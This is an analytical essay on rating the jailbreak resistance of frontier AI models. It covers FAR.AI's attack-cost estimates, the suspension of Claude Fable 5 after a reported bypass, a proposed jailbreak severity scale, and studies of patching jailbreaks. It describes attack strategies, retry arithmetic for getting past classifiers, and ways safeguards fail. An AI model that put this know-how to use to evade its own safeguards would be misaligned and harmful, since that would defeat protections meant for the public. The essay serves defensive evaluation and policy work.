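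Developers have released stronger models since July. GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would still need only about 34 tries at Astra for a 95% chance of success, up from six at Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the model in use, so an actual attacker would face more defenses. It also describes a better test, which gives an adaptive attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the newer Fable 5.1.

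The newest public comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), has much the same limitation as FAR.AI's. Its index tests refusals under common attack techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions. It fixes one gap in the leaderboard by also scoring models on whether they answer harmless requests about the same subjects.

### Why surviving an attack proves so little

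The Air Force's proof test of the F-111 set a bound only because a wing that survives a heavy load will survive lighter ones. Nobody knows how to rank prompts that way, so a strong red-teaming result does not set a similar bound.

Counting the techniques in an attack doesn't measure its load, because Timm and colleagues found that adding certain techniques made a combination less likely to succeed. A technique also has no fixed strength, since some helped on one model or in one field and did little in another. The tester's skill isn't a good measure either, because a model that withstands an expert's favourite method may still fail against a clumsier one that the expert never tried.

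GPT-5.5 resisted the 1,500 combinations, so it would have passed if they had been a proof test. That result made it likely that the model would resist most other combinations drawn in the same way, but it gave no upper bound on how well an adaptive attack could do.

A model that fails the Minimal Standard has a dangerous weakness, just as an F-111 that broke in the cold chamber had a dangerous crack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls a clean result "not a certificate of safety", but a model that falls short can be broken with techniques that its competitors already stop.

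### The cost of a break as a strength rating

The best reply to all this is that attackers have limited time and money. A developer doesn't need to show that no jailbreak exists if finding one takes more of either than any likely attacker has. Those limits would then bound the attacks a model has to withstand, roughly as a load limit bounds the forces a wing has to withstand.

FAR.AI has worked out how to estimate it. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicate jailbreaks, the calculation is:

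cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The hypothetical attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining combination on about 100 requests, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Under these assumptions, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 (chemical weapons) and $206 (cyberattacks), and one for Gemini costs between $307 and $581. FAR.AI's announcement gives only $24 for a Grok cyberattack jailbreak, apparently because it divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher figure is probably more realistic for an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak.

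These numbers depend heavily on how the attacker works. Without the quick first trial, the cost for cyberattacks on Gemini rises from $581 to about $6,200 for the same model. The ranking of the four models held under every change FAR.AI made to its assumptions, so the ratings are good for comparing models even if the dollar amounts are rough.

Unlike the strength of a wing, the cost of breaking a model's safeguards can also fall after the rating even if the safeguards don't change. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, so would each break, and a $14,000 rating would fall to $1,400. A better search method also lowers the cost, by reducing the number of attempts needed. CNAS describes the automated method that the UK institute announced in February 2026 as the start of a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

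Developers can pay for automated search too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after release. At an assumed $1 per GPU hour, that would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,000. Such spending can make jailbreaks considerably more expensive to find, because OpenAI can fix the ones it finds before attackers discover them.

Sharing is a more serious problem for the rating. An attacker who spends $14,000 on a jailbreak and passes it to 1,000 others reduces the cost to $14 per person. Gleave cites Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already trains members of different cells to jailbreak language models. CNAS therefore proposes to judge a jailbreak partly by its diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks similarly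 includes how easily attackers could discover and use a jailbreak, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Sharing a jailbreak also carries a risk for attackers, because the developer is more likely to learn of one that circulates widely. Gleave expects jailbreaks for the strongest models to become like zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and that attackers keep secret because they are valuable. Secrecy would keep these jailbreaks hard for everyone else to obtain, but it would also leave the flaws unfixed for longer.

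Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Fable 5's $14,000 rating offers the public little protection from someone who can get equally useful help from Grok for $58. Aviation is different, because a badly built aircraft doesn't make a well-built one less safe. Fable 5's rating matters more when the model can do things that Grok can't.

FAR.AI's figures cover only the cost of using the models. An attacker may also have to pay for new accounts, because a developer that monitors its service may close an account after a few suspicious requests. Gleave thinks such bans are currently weak because resellers make new accounts cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make losing an account expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are.

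A cost rating seems worth having, as long as it comes with a date, a field and a description of the attacker. It is much stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than that it is secure. FAR.AI broke Grok for $58, so an attacker with the same tools would need to spend no more than that. If FAR.AI spends its budget without breaking Fable 5, the result only sets a minimum cost for its own method, and somebody else may have a cheaper one.

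### Is aircraft safety a fair comparison?

FAR.AI argues that AI safeguards need backups like those that let a plane land safely after an engine fails. AI safety researchers have publicly debated whether such comparisons make sense. Their debate is mainly about AI systems that might work against the people running them, and secondarily about misuse by outsiders, but much of it applies to jailbreaks.

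Critics of the aircraft model argue that AI deployments differ from aircraft in two ways. First, an aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, and the main task is to keep the failure rate low under realistic conditions. An AI deployment may have only one or a few components that nobody understands, with fairly simple software around them. Second, somebody in the system may be an adversary. The critics therefore think that protecting an organisation against a disloyal employee is a closer model than building an aircraft.

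Defenders of the comparison accept that the two situations differ, and think people should notice the difference. Passengers would not board an aircraft if its makers could only roughly guess the chance of disaster. If nobody can make as good a safety case for a powerful AI system as for an aircraft, defenders see that as a failure of current knowledge that research might correct, and a reason to worry about deploying the system in the meantime. Critics largely share this worry, but the two sides disagree about whether aviation's methods would help.

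On jailbreaks, the critics have the stronger argument about methods. Someone who gets past one AI safeguard will immediately start work on the next, whereas an engine failure on one wing doesn't lead anyone to attack the engine on the other. Aviation handles its own adversaries separately from mechanical failures. Airlines deal with cracks by inspecting aircraft at set intervals, but they screen passengers for bombs, and nobody calculates a safe interval between screenings.

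Gleave spent most of his decade in this field convinced that attackers would always win. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in one important task, stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges. An attacker can fool an image classifier with a small change to the picture. Misusing a language model is harder because the attacker has to convey the harmful goal to the model and keep it working toward that goal for thousands of words, and any monitor along the way may detect the misuse. He is less hopeful about cyberattacks, where the harmful request often looks like ordinary programming.

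## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5: when does a known flaw justify grounding a model?

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, had been out of service only weeks before FAR.AI published its results. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, switched it off for everyone three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards.

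If one known jailbreak were enough to ground a model, hardly any leading model could stay in service. Aviation regulators don't have to ground every aircraft type in which somebody finds a crack, because an engineer can measure the crack and calculate the length it can safely reach. In June 2026 there was no agreed way to make a similar assessment of a jailbreak.

### From release to return

Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend important software.

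According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic mentions only Amazon.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)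 cites a US official who confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. CNAS and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describe the order as a first for US export controls.

CNAS says the department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both accounts may be true, but by that evening Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed had prompted the order, so it had some information about the concern.

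On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### The case for the order and the case against it

According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the letter cited national security. Neither explains why this jailbreak called for a withdrawal, but a good argument can be made from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Without safeguards, the model turned known Firefox crashes into fully working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had gained access to them.

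Only the safeguards stop Fable 5 from doing the same for any customer. An official who hears that they have failed has reason to worry that the public may soon have something close to Mythos 5. Attackers can also use a jailbreak as soon as they have it, whereas a crack usually takes time to become dangerous. On 12 June, nobody in government could have known how much more the Amazon technique might unlock.

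Anthropic replied on 12 June that the bypass was narrow, amounting to a request to review a particular codebase, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

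That comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results did not require Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, although it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and its second added the exploit code, which made its account somewhat less flattering. Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive, but exploit development is on its own list of high-risk activities that Fable 5 is supposed to refuse.

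Anthropic objected to the standard for the recall as well as to the facts. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, developers would have to stop releasing new models. The company does not oppose government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test the safeguards before release.

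Outside experts have been more critical of the process than of either side's conclusion. While the model was still offline, CNAS called the severity of the flaw contested and blamed the lack of an established way to assess it. The AI Frontiers article, co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, says that in Gleave's experience, AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't promise to act. At about the same time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic was also disputing a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch. The company said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

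Anthropic was probably right about the Amazon finding, judging by the evidence published since. But much of that evidence took two weeks to assemble, and on 12 June officials had only a partner's warning and Anthropic's assurance.

### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS's account of the UK institute's quick success against the model seems to contradict this. Both accounts rely on the same test, and they differ because of what each leaves out.

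According to the institute's summary, quoted in the system card, its testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to use software tools to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, a limitation that CNAS omits, but they were still modifying their method when Anthropic released the model.

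Anthropic's statement depends on how it defines a universal jailbreak. The system card defines it as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and most of Anthropic's testing used tasks that involved real work, such as compromising a target system from start to finish. A jailbreak that answers many separate questions but can't finish a task does not qualify. Under the looser definition in common use, the institute's first jailbreak might well have counted. The statement was accurate under Anthropic's definition, but a reader who knew only the statement would have thought the safeguards stronger than they were.

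The institute warned against treating its hours as a measure of strength, because the testing was rushed and its methods needed substantial adaptation to long agent tasks. Results from other testers were mostly good for Anthropic:

- Anthropic's automated attacker, which could back up and try again after a block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.
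- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used one jailbreak strategy to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, but needed five days to adapt it to the safeguards as launched. It tested a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protection.
- Participants in the public bounty also attacked a protected Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. They couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

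Before the trouble in June, Anthropic had written that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It did not expect them to hold indefinitely, and it released the model on the assumption that someone would find a flaw, much as the Air Force assumes that a new airframe contains one. But it had no way to convince anyone else that a particular flaw was small.

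### The safety margin and the repair

Anthropic's argument about size depends on its safety margin, the requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
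| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging; secure coding; installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A minor jailbreak gets answers that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, but says that minor jailbreaks may sometimes also get answers to ambiguous requests beyond this precautionary margin.

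The margin works like the safety factor in a wing, except that an engineer can measure how much reserve strength a cracked wing has left. Anthropic has to judge which side of the line an answer falls on, and the Amazon exploit code shows that people can disagree about it. The line also moves as other models improve, because finding a given vulnerability counts as high-risk while only Fable 5 can do it and as low-risk once other widely available models can.

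To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Whether those responses are harmless matters because an attacker can retry. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, about 300 tries would give a 95% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it.

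The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In effect, the repair widened Fable 5's already wide margin to cover more of the work that Anthropic wants to allow. It therefore disrupted programmers' work to fix a flaw that, by Anthropic's account, had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier to reduce these false alarms.

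Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department that ordered the suspension had researchers who thought the original safeguards were strong, which suggests that the new classifier was not the only reason for lifting the order.

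### How aviation regulators ground aircraft

The FAA usually handles a known flaw with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order it issues when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and expects to find it in others of the same design. The FAA describes the condition, tells operators what to do about it, and sets a deadline. Depending on the danger, it may require one inspection, repeated inspections, or a modification, or it may ground the aircraft until mechanics have done the work.

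After the Lusaka accident, the FAA tightened its orders step by step as engineers learned more, first requiring a visual inspection and eventually an extra structural member. Those orders covered a specific part on a specific design. The Air Force took the more drastic step of grounding every F-111 immediately, before it understood the failure.

The F-111 grounding is the better precedent for the Commerce Department. A short, complete halt is reasonable when a flaw might be catastrophic and nobody knows its extent, even if the flaw later turns out to be minor. The later proof tests justified the Air Force's caution. But that grounding followed a fatal crash, whereas no one has linked the Amazon technique to an attack.

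The directive of 12 June was also a poor substitute for an airworthiness order. Anthropic says it contained no specific details of the concern, so the company can't have learned from it what to repair. It restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for an American. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a model with fewer safeguards and so had little need to jailbreak Fable 5. The government then allowed some of those users to have Mythos 5 back before it cleared Fable 5 to return.

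The Air Force had to proof-test its F-111s one by one, whereas Anthropic can put a new classifier in front of every user at once, so a suspension need not last long if the developer knows what to fix. However, withdrawing an AI model may achieve less than grounding an aircraft. A grounded F-111 can't lose a wing in flight, but someone who wanted the results in Amazon's report could have obtained them from several other models throughout the suspension.

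Withdrawal makes most sense when a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere and the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak by other means. On present evidence, the Amazon technique met neither condition. Officials needed a way to establish that within hours or days, using evidence that did not come only from Anthropic.

### A critical size for jailbreaks

By the end of the suspension, Anthropic had begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It published an early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), soon after Fable 5 returned. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it.

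An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

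If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores, C, B, W and D, add up to a total that determines the band:

S = C + B + W + D

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", which helps to explain why it adds the scores. If each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor k, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the dangers:

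danger ∝ k^C × k^B × k^W × k^D = k^S

Adding the scores makes some sense, because a technique that works on several times as many targets and is also several times easier to use is more dangerous on both counts. But a jailbreak with 4 points for capability gain and none for anything else would have the same total as one with a single point on every axis, even though the first might reveal one devastating flaw in widely used software and the second might be a mild nuisance.

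Anthropic handles such cases by treating the total as a minimum, so assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk.

The floor partly answers Gleave's complaint, since a developer can't argue a score down after adding it up. But the developer can still choose low scores to begin with. The discoverability axis makes that fairly easy, because a technique gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, however little work it took to find. The UK institute found its first Fable 5 jailbreak in only hours, and another skilled team might be just as fast, since keeping one discovery secret doesn't make the next one harder.

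The clause about combinations addresses the problem behind the Aloha accident, in which many cracks, each too small to matter alone, joined up. An attacker could similarly use a different narrow jailbreak for each stage of an attack. Engineers can calculate how much faster a crack grows when other cracks are nearby. Anthropic leaves the adjustment for combinations to the assessor's judgement, and the assessor has to know which other jailbreaks are still open. A developer may know this about its own models, but an attacker can use another company's model for any stage where that model is easier to jailbreak.

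The scale also does not define a critical size. An engineer finds a crack's critical length by working back from the load the part must carry. Nobody has specified an equivalent for jailbreaks, such as how much extra capability attackers could gain before the harm became unacceptable. In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic commits to a specific response only for the most severe class, for which it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, and a regulator would want to act well before that point.

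### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives three examples of a jailbroken model that can find it. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set in the present, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three examples.

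A CJS score needs a date, and the assessor has to revisit it, because a jailbreak's severity can change even if nobody fixes the flaw. A jailbreak can become harmless as public tools catch up with what it unlocks. It can also become more serious overnight if someone publishes it, or if a developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards. A crack in an aircraft part can also become more dangerous, through harder flying, but it stays dangerous until somebody repairs the part, even if other aircraft have cracks too.

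Anthropic's defence in June also relied mainly on comparison with available tools. If its tests with weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would probably have scored zero for capability gain, and so CJS-0 overall. Anthropic drafted the scale during the dispute and the scale supports its side, so suspicion is fair. But CNAS, which had no such stake, also proposed a low severity rating for capabilities that are already available.

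The harder problem is that poorly protected models reduce the extra risk from jailbreaks of other models. If one company's model will help with an attack for a few dollars, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model adds little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' flaws as a reason to leave its own unfixed, and the total risk stays the same.

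### Rival scales and the experience of software security

In June, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own. They overlap with Anthropic's but are not the same.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the jailbreak covers | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it survives a long conversation or agent task | No separate axis | Depth |
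| How much effort an attack takes once someone has the technique | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's depth axis would have been useful in June. The institute's jailbreak covered several kinds of question but could not reliably sustain a long attack. An assessor using CNAS's axes could have recorded those two facts separately, whereas a label of "universal" or "not universal" would omit one of them.

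*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI companies, had proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the industry seems to be converging at least on what to measure.

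Ferreira compares the Forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem that will never be fully solved needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations can decide what to deal with first. It says AI developers are having to learn this in months, whereas the software security field took two decades.

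Those two decades also showed that a maintenance team can't tell from such fixed scores which of two serious flaws is more urgent in a given week. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) gives it only 3 on the company's own scale, which reflects what attackers are doing now, and gives 9 to a flaw in a remote-support product that attackers are exploiting against chosen victims. CrowdSec thinks much of the remaining scanning for Log4Shell comes from security teams and stragglers. The company sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the argument.

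None of Anthropic's four axes directly measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Assessors can consider it when deciding whether to raise a score, and Anthropic's example of the most severe class involves active use. Developers are well placed to check for active use because they can search their own traffic. Since the launch, Anthropic has kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. CrowdSec says the most dangerous exploitation of a software flaw happens in the first hours and days. US federal agencies now have 72 hours to fix the riskiest exploited flaws in internet-facing systems, which is less than a sixth of the time the Fable 5 suspension lasted.

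Scores may also fail to distinguish one attack from another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other established methods to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. The scores hardly varied between types of attack. Language models made the assessments, which may account for some of the uniformity, but the result still supports building a separate scale for jailbreaks. CJS and the Forum's version could be checked for the same problem by having several independent assessors score the same jailbreaks, to see whether the assessors agree and whether the scores differ from one jailbreak to another.

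CNAS would have the government make the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and judge its severity. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Under this arrangement, the agencies rather than Anthropic would have made the comparison with weaker models in June, perhaps before the order instead of after it.

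The response would then depend on the result. For a minor jailbreak, a patch might be enough. A more serious one could lead to wider changes in the safeguards, access only for users with a verified identity, or complete withdrawal. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. The middle options were unavailable in June. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify who its users were, so an order that applied only to foreign nationals shut the model down for everyone.

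## The rapid response experiment: does finding and patching jailbreaks use up the supply?

AI developers rely on patching jailbreaks as people find them. If a model has few jailbreaks, or if each patch blocks many of them, this work will gradually use up the supply. Otherwise, a developer could patch for years with little effect on attackers.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single repair can block. They proposed that developers stop looking for a defence that resists every jailbreak and concentrate on noticing new ones and blocking them quickly. By then, attackers had publicly broken several of the best new defences within hours of release.

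### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues took six published attack strategies and prepared two versions of each. The defender saw examples of only one version. The other represented an attacker who changes a known method to get around a new defence. The targets were GPT-4o and two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads a prompt before the model does. The procedure had four steps:

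1. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each strategy.
2. A language model makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the examples, aiming them at other harmful requests.
3. The defender updates the defence using the examples, the imitations and a stock of harmless prompts from real users.
4. The researchers attack again with fresh prompts in both versions, and count how many harmless prompts the system now refuses.

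Retraining the filter worked best of the five defenses tested. After training on one example of each jailbreak strategy, the filter cut the success rate of the versions it had seen by 99.6%, averaged across the models, and of unseen versions by 93.6%. An attacker who modified a jailbreak kept 6.4% of its original success rate, sixteen times as much as one who reused it unchanged.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both versions. With the imitations, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Generating the imitations with the most capable model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven. Some imitations were useless because they no longer contained the harmful request, but the method still worked.

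Other methods worked less well when the attacks changed. In one, a language model wrote text patterns that matched known jailbreaks. This cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did much worse against the variants, presumably because their wording didn't fit the patterns. A simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of prompts had the same weakness. Another method added a reminder of the model's principles to each prompt, and it hardly improved when the researchers supplied more imitations.

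Retraining the filter barely increased refusals of harmless prompts. That result is slightly optimistic, because the harmless prompts in the training data and in the test came from the same collection of chats. A developer whose customers ask different questions might see more harmless prompts refused.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the variants in advance. Nobody studied the retrained filter and then attacked it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the technique might design attacks to get around it. The experiment also assumed that the developer would notice a successful jailbreak soon afterwards, and even then the first one has already succeeded. Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, and may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm.

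### What a patch leaves behind

Retraining a filter stops the known attack, but nobody knows how many others still work. Retraining might even open a gap, since it changes how the filter judges every prompt. Peng and colleagues tested only their six strategies, so they could not tell whether the new filter let through other attacks that the old one had blocked. In aircraft repair, by contrast, engineers know how strong a replacement part is. Repairs can still do harm, as in the China Airlines crash of 2002, but investigators were able to trace that damage to one repair.

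No public study seems to have followed a commercial model through a series of patches and measured how each one affected new attacks. The closest equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute's testing of GPT-5.6, which found universal jailbreaks in every round despite OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic published its Fable 5 patch's success rate against the reported technique, but not against variations on it.

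Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that most repairs have been too narrow, because developers block the particular mechanism of an attack and leave many similar routes open. They expect attackers to keep winning because a new jailbreak takes much less effort than a new defence. They mention a short, widely known phrase that could override a business's own instructions to OpenAI's leading models. This flaw was easy to find but went unrepaired for 22 months, until July 2024.

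Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and the 2024 results are evidence against its most pessimistic reading, because one retrained filter stopped most variants. Developers also disagree about this. An AI Frontiers article reports Google's statement that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but argues that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

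### A million bugs and two testers

The best-known argument that patching can't keep up is about ordinary software. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each surfacing on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code and dozens of experts, and can test for ten million hours a year.

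A million bugs that each surface once in a billion hours will together produce one discovery per 1,000 hours:

Paddy: 1,000 hours ÷ 1,000 = 1 bug

Brian: 10,000,000 hours ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 bugs

Brian has done ten thousand times as much work as Paddy but has found only 1% of the bugs. There is about a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them, so Paddy can probably still get in.

The published paper instead gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would be right if he had a hundred million hours. The error makes Brian's position look better than it is, so correcting it strengthens the argument. Anderson's later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, uses the same bugs with consistent arithmetic. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one, and a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of finding that particular bug first, which works out at about 0.1%.

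More time doesn't solve Brian's problem. After ten years at the corrected rate, Paddy has about ten bugs and Brian has roughly a 10% chance of having found any given one, so about nine of the ten would still work.

Anderson considered three ways out. The first, that perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security, doesn't help much, because Paddy can recruit a hundred volunteers or trade with other attackers. The second is to make the critical part of the system small enough to search completely, but he thought commercial pressure would prevent this. The third, which bears most directly on jailbreaks, is that a single fix might remove many bugs at once. He suggested that a new compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, might eliminate a whole type of memory error.

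It is easy to work out how much that would help. Let N be the number of flaws and g the number that each patch removes. Let D be the defender's testing time divided by the time an attacker needs to find one flaw in the unpatched system. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, the chance that the defender has already closed the attacker's flaw is:

P = 1 − e^(−gD/N)

Brian's D is 10,000. The table keeps it there and changes the other two numbers.

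| Flaws (N) | Removed by each patch (g) | Chance that the attacker's flaw is already closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 | over 99.99% |

How hard the flaws are to use up depends only on the ratio N/g. A million flaws in a thousand families are no harder to use up than a thousand separate flaws, provided each patch closes its whole family.

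The assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find matters just as much. Anderson's later paper also describes a model in which some bugs surface far more readily than others, so testers on both sides find the easy ones first. Under that model, the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair falls roughly as:

failure rate ≈ K/t

K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate, and an attacker who tests the same way as the defender has to search for about as long as the defender already has. If K is near 1, Paddy would almost certainly find nothing in 1,000 hours when Brian has already spent ten million.

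But Paddy may test differently. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, until someone else tests it and quickly finds several bugs. Similarly, GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not the UK institute's, though the two groups may have tested different versions of its safeguards.

### Do software flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable decline in the rate at which people reported security flaws. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only one of the four years he studied, 1999, showed a clear decline. Under assumptions that favoured depletion, he estimated that half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that the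 supply was effectively endless.

Rescorla took his dates from a public database that did not always list every affected version. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, instead traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They studied seven and a half years of its history, focusing on flaws that were present at the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. The best-fitting model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

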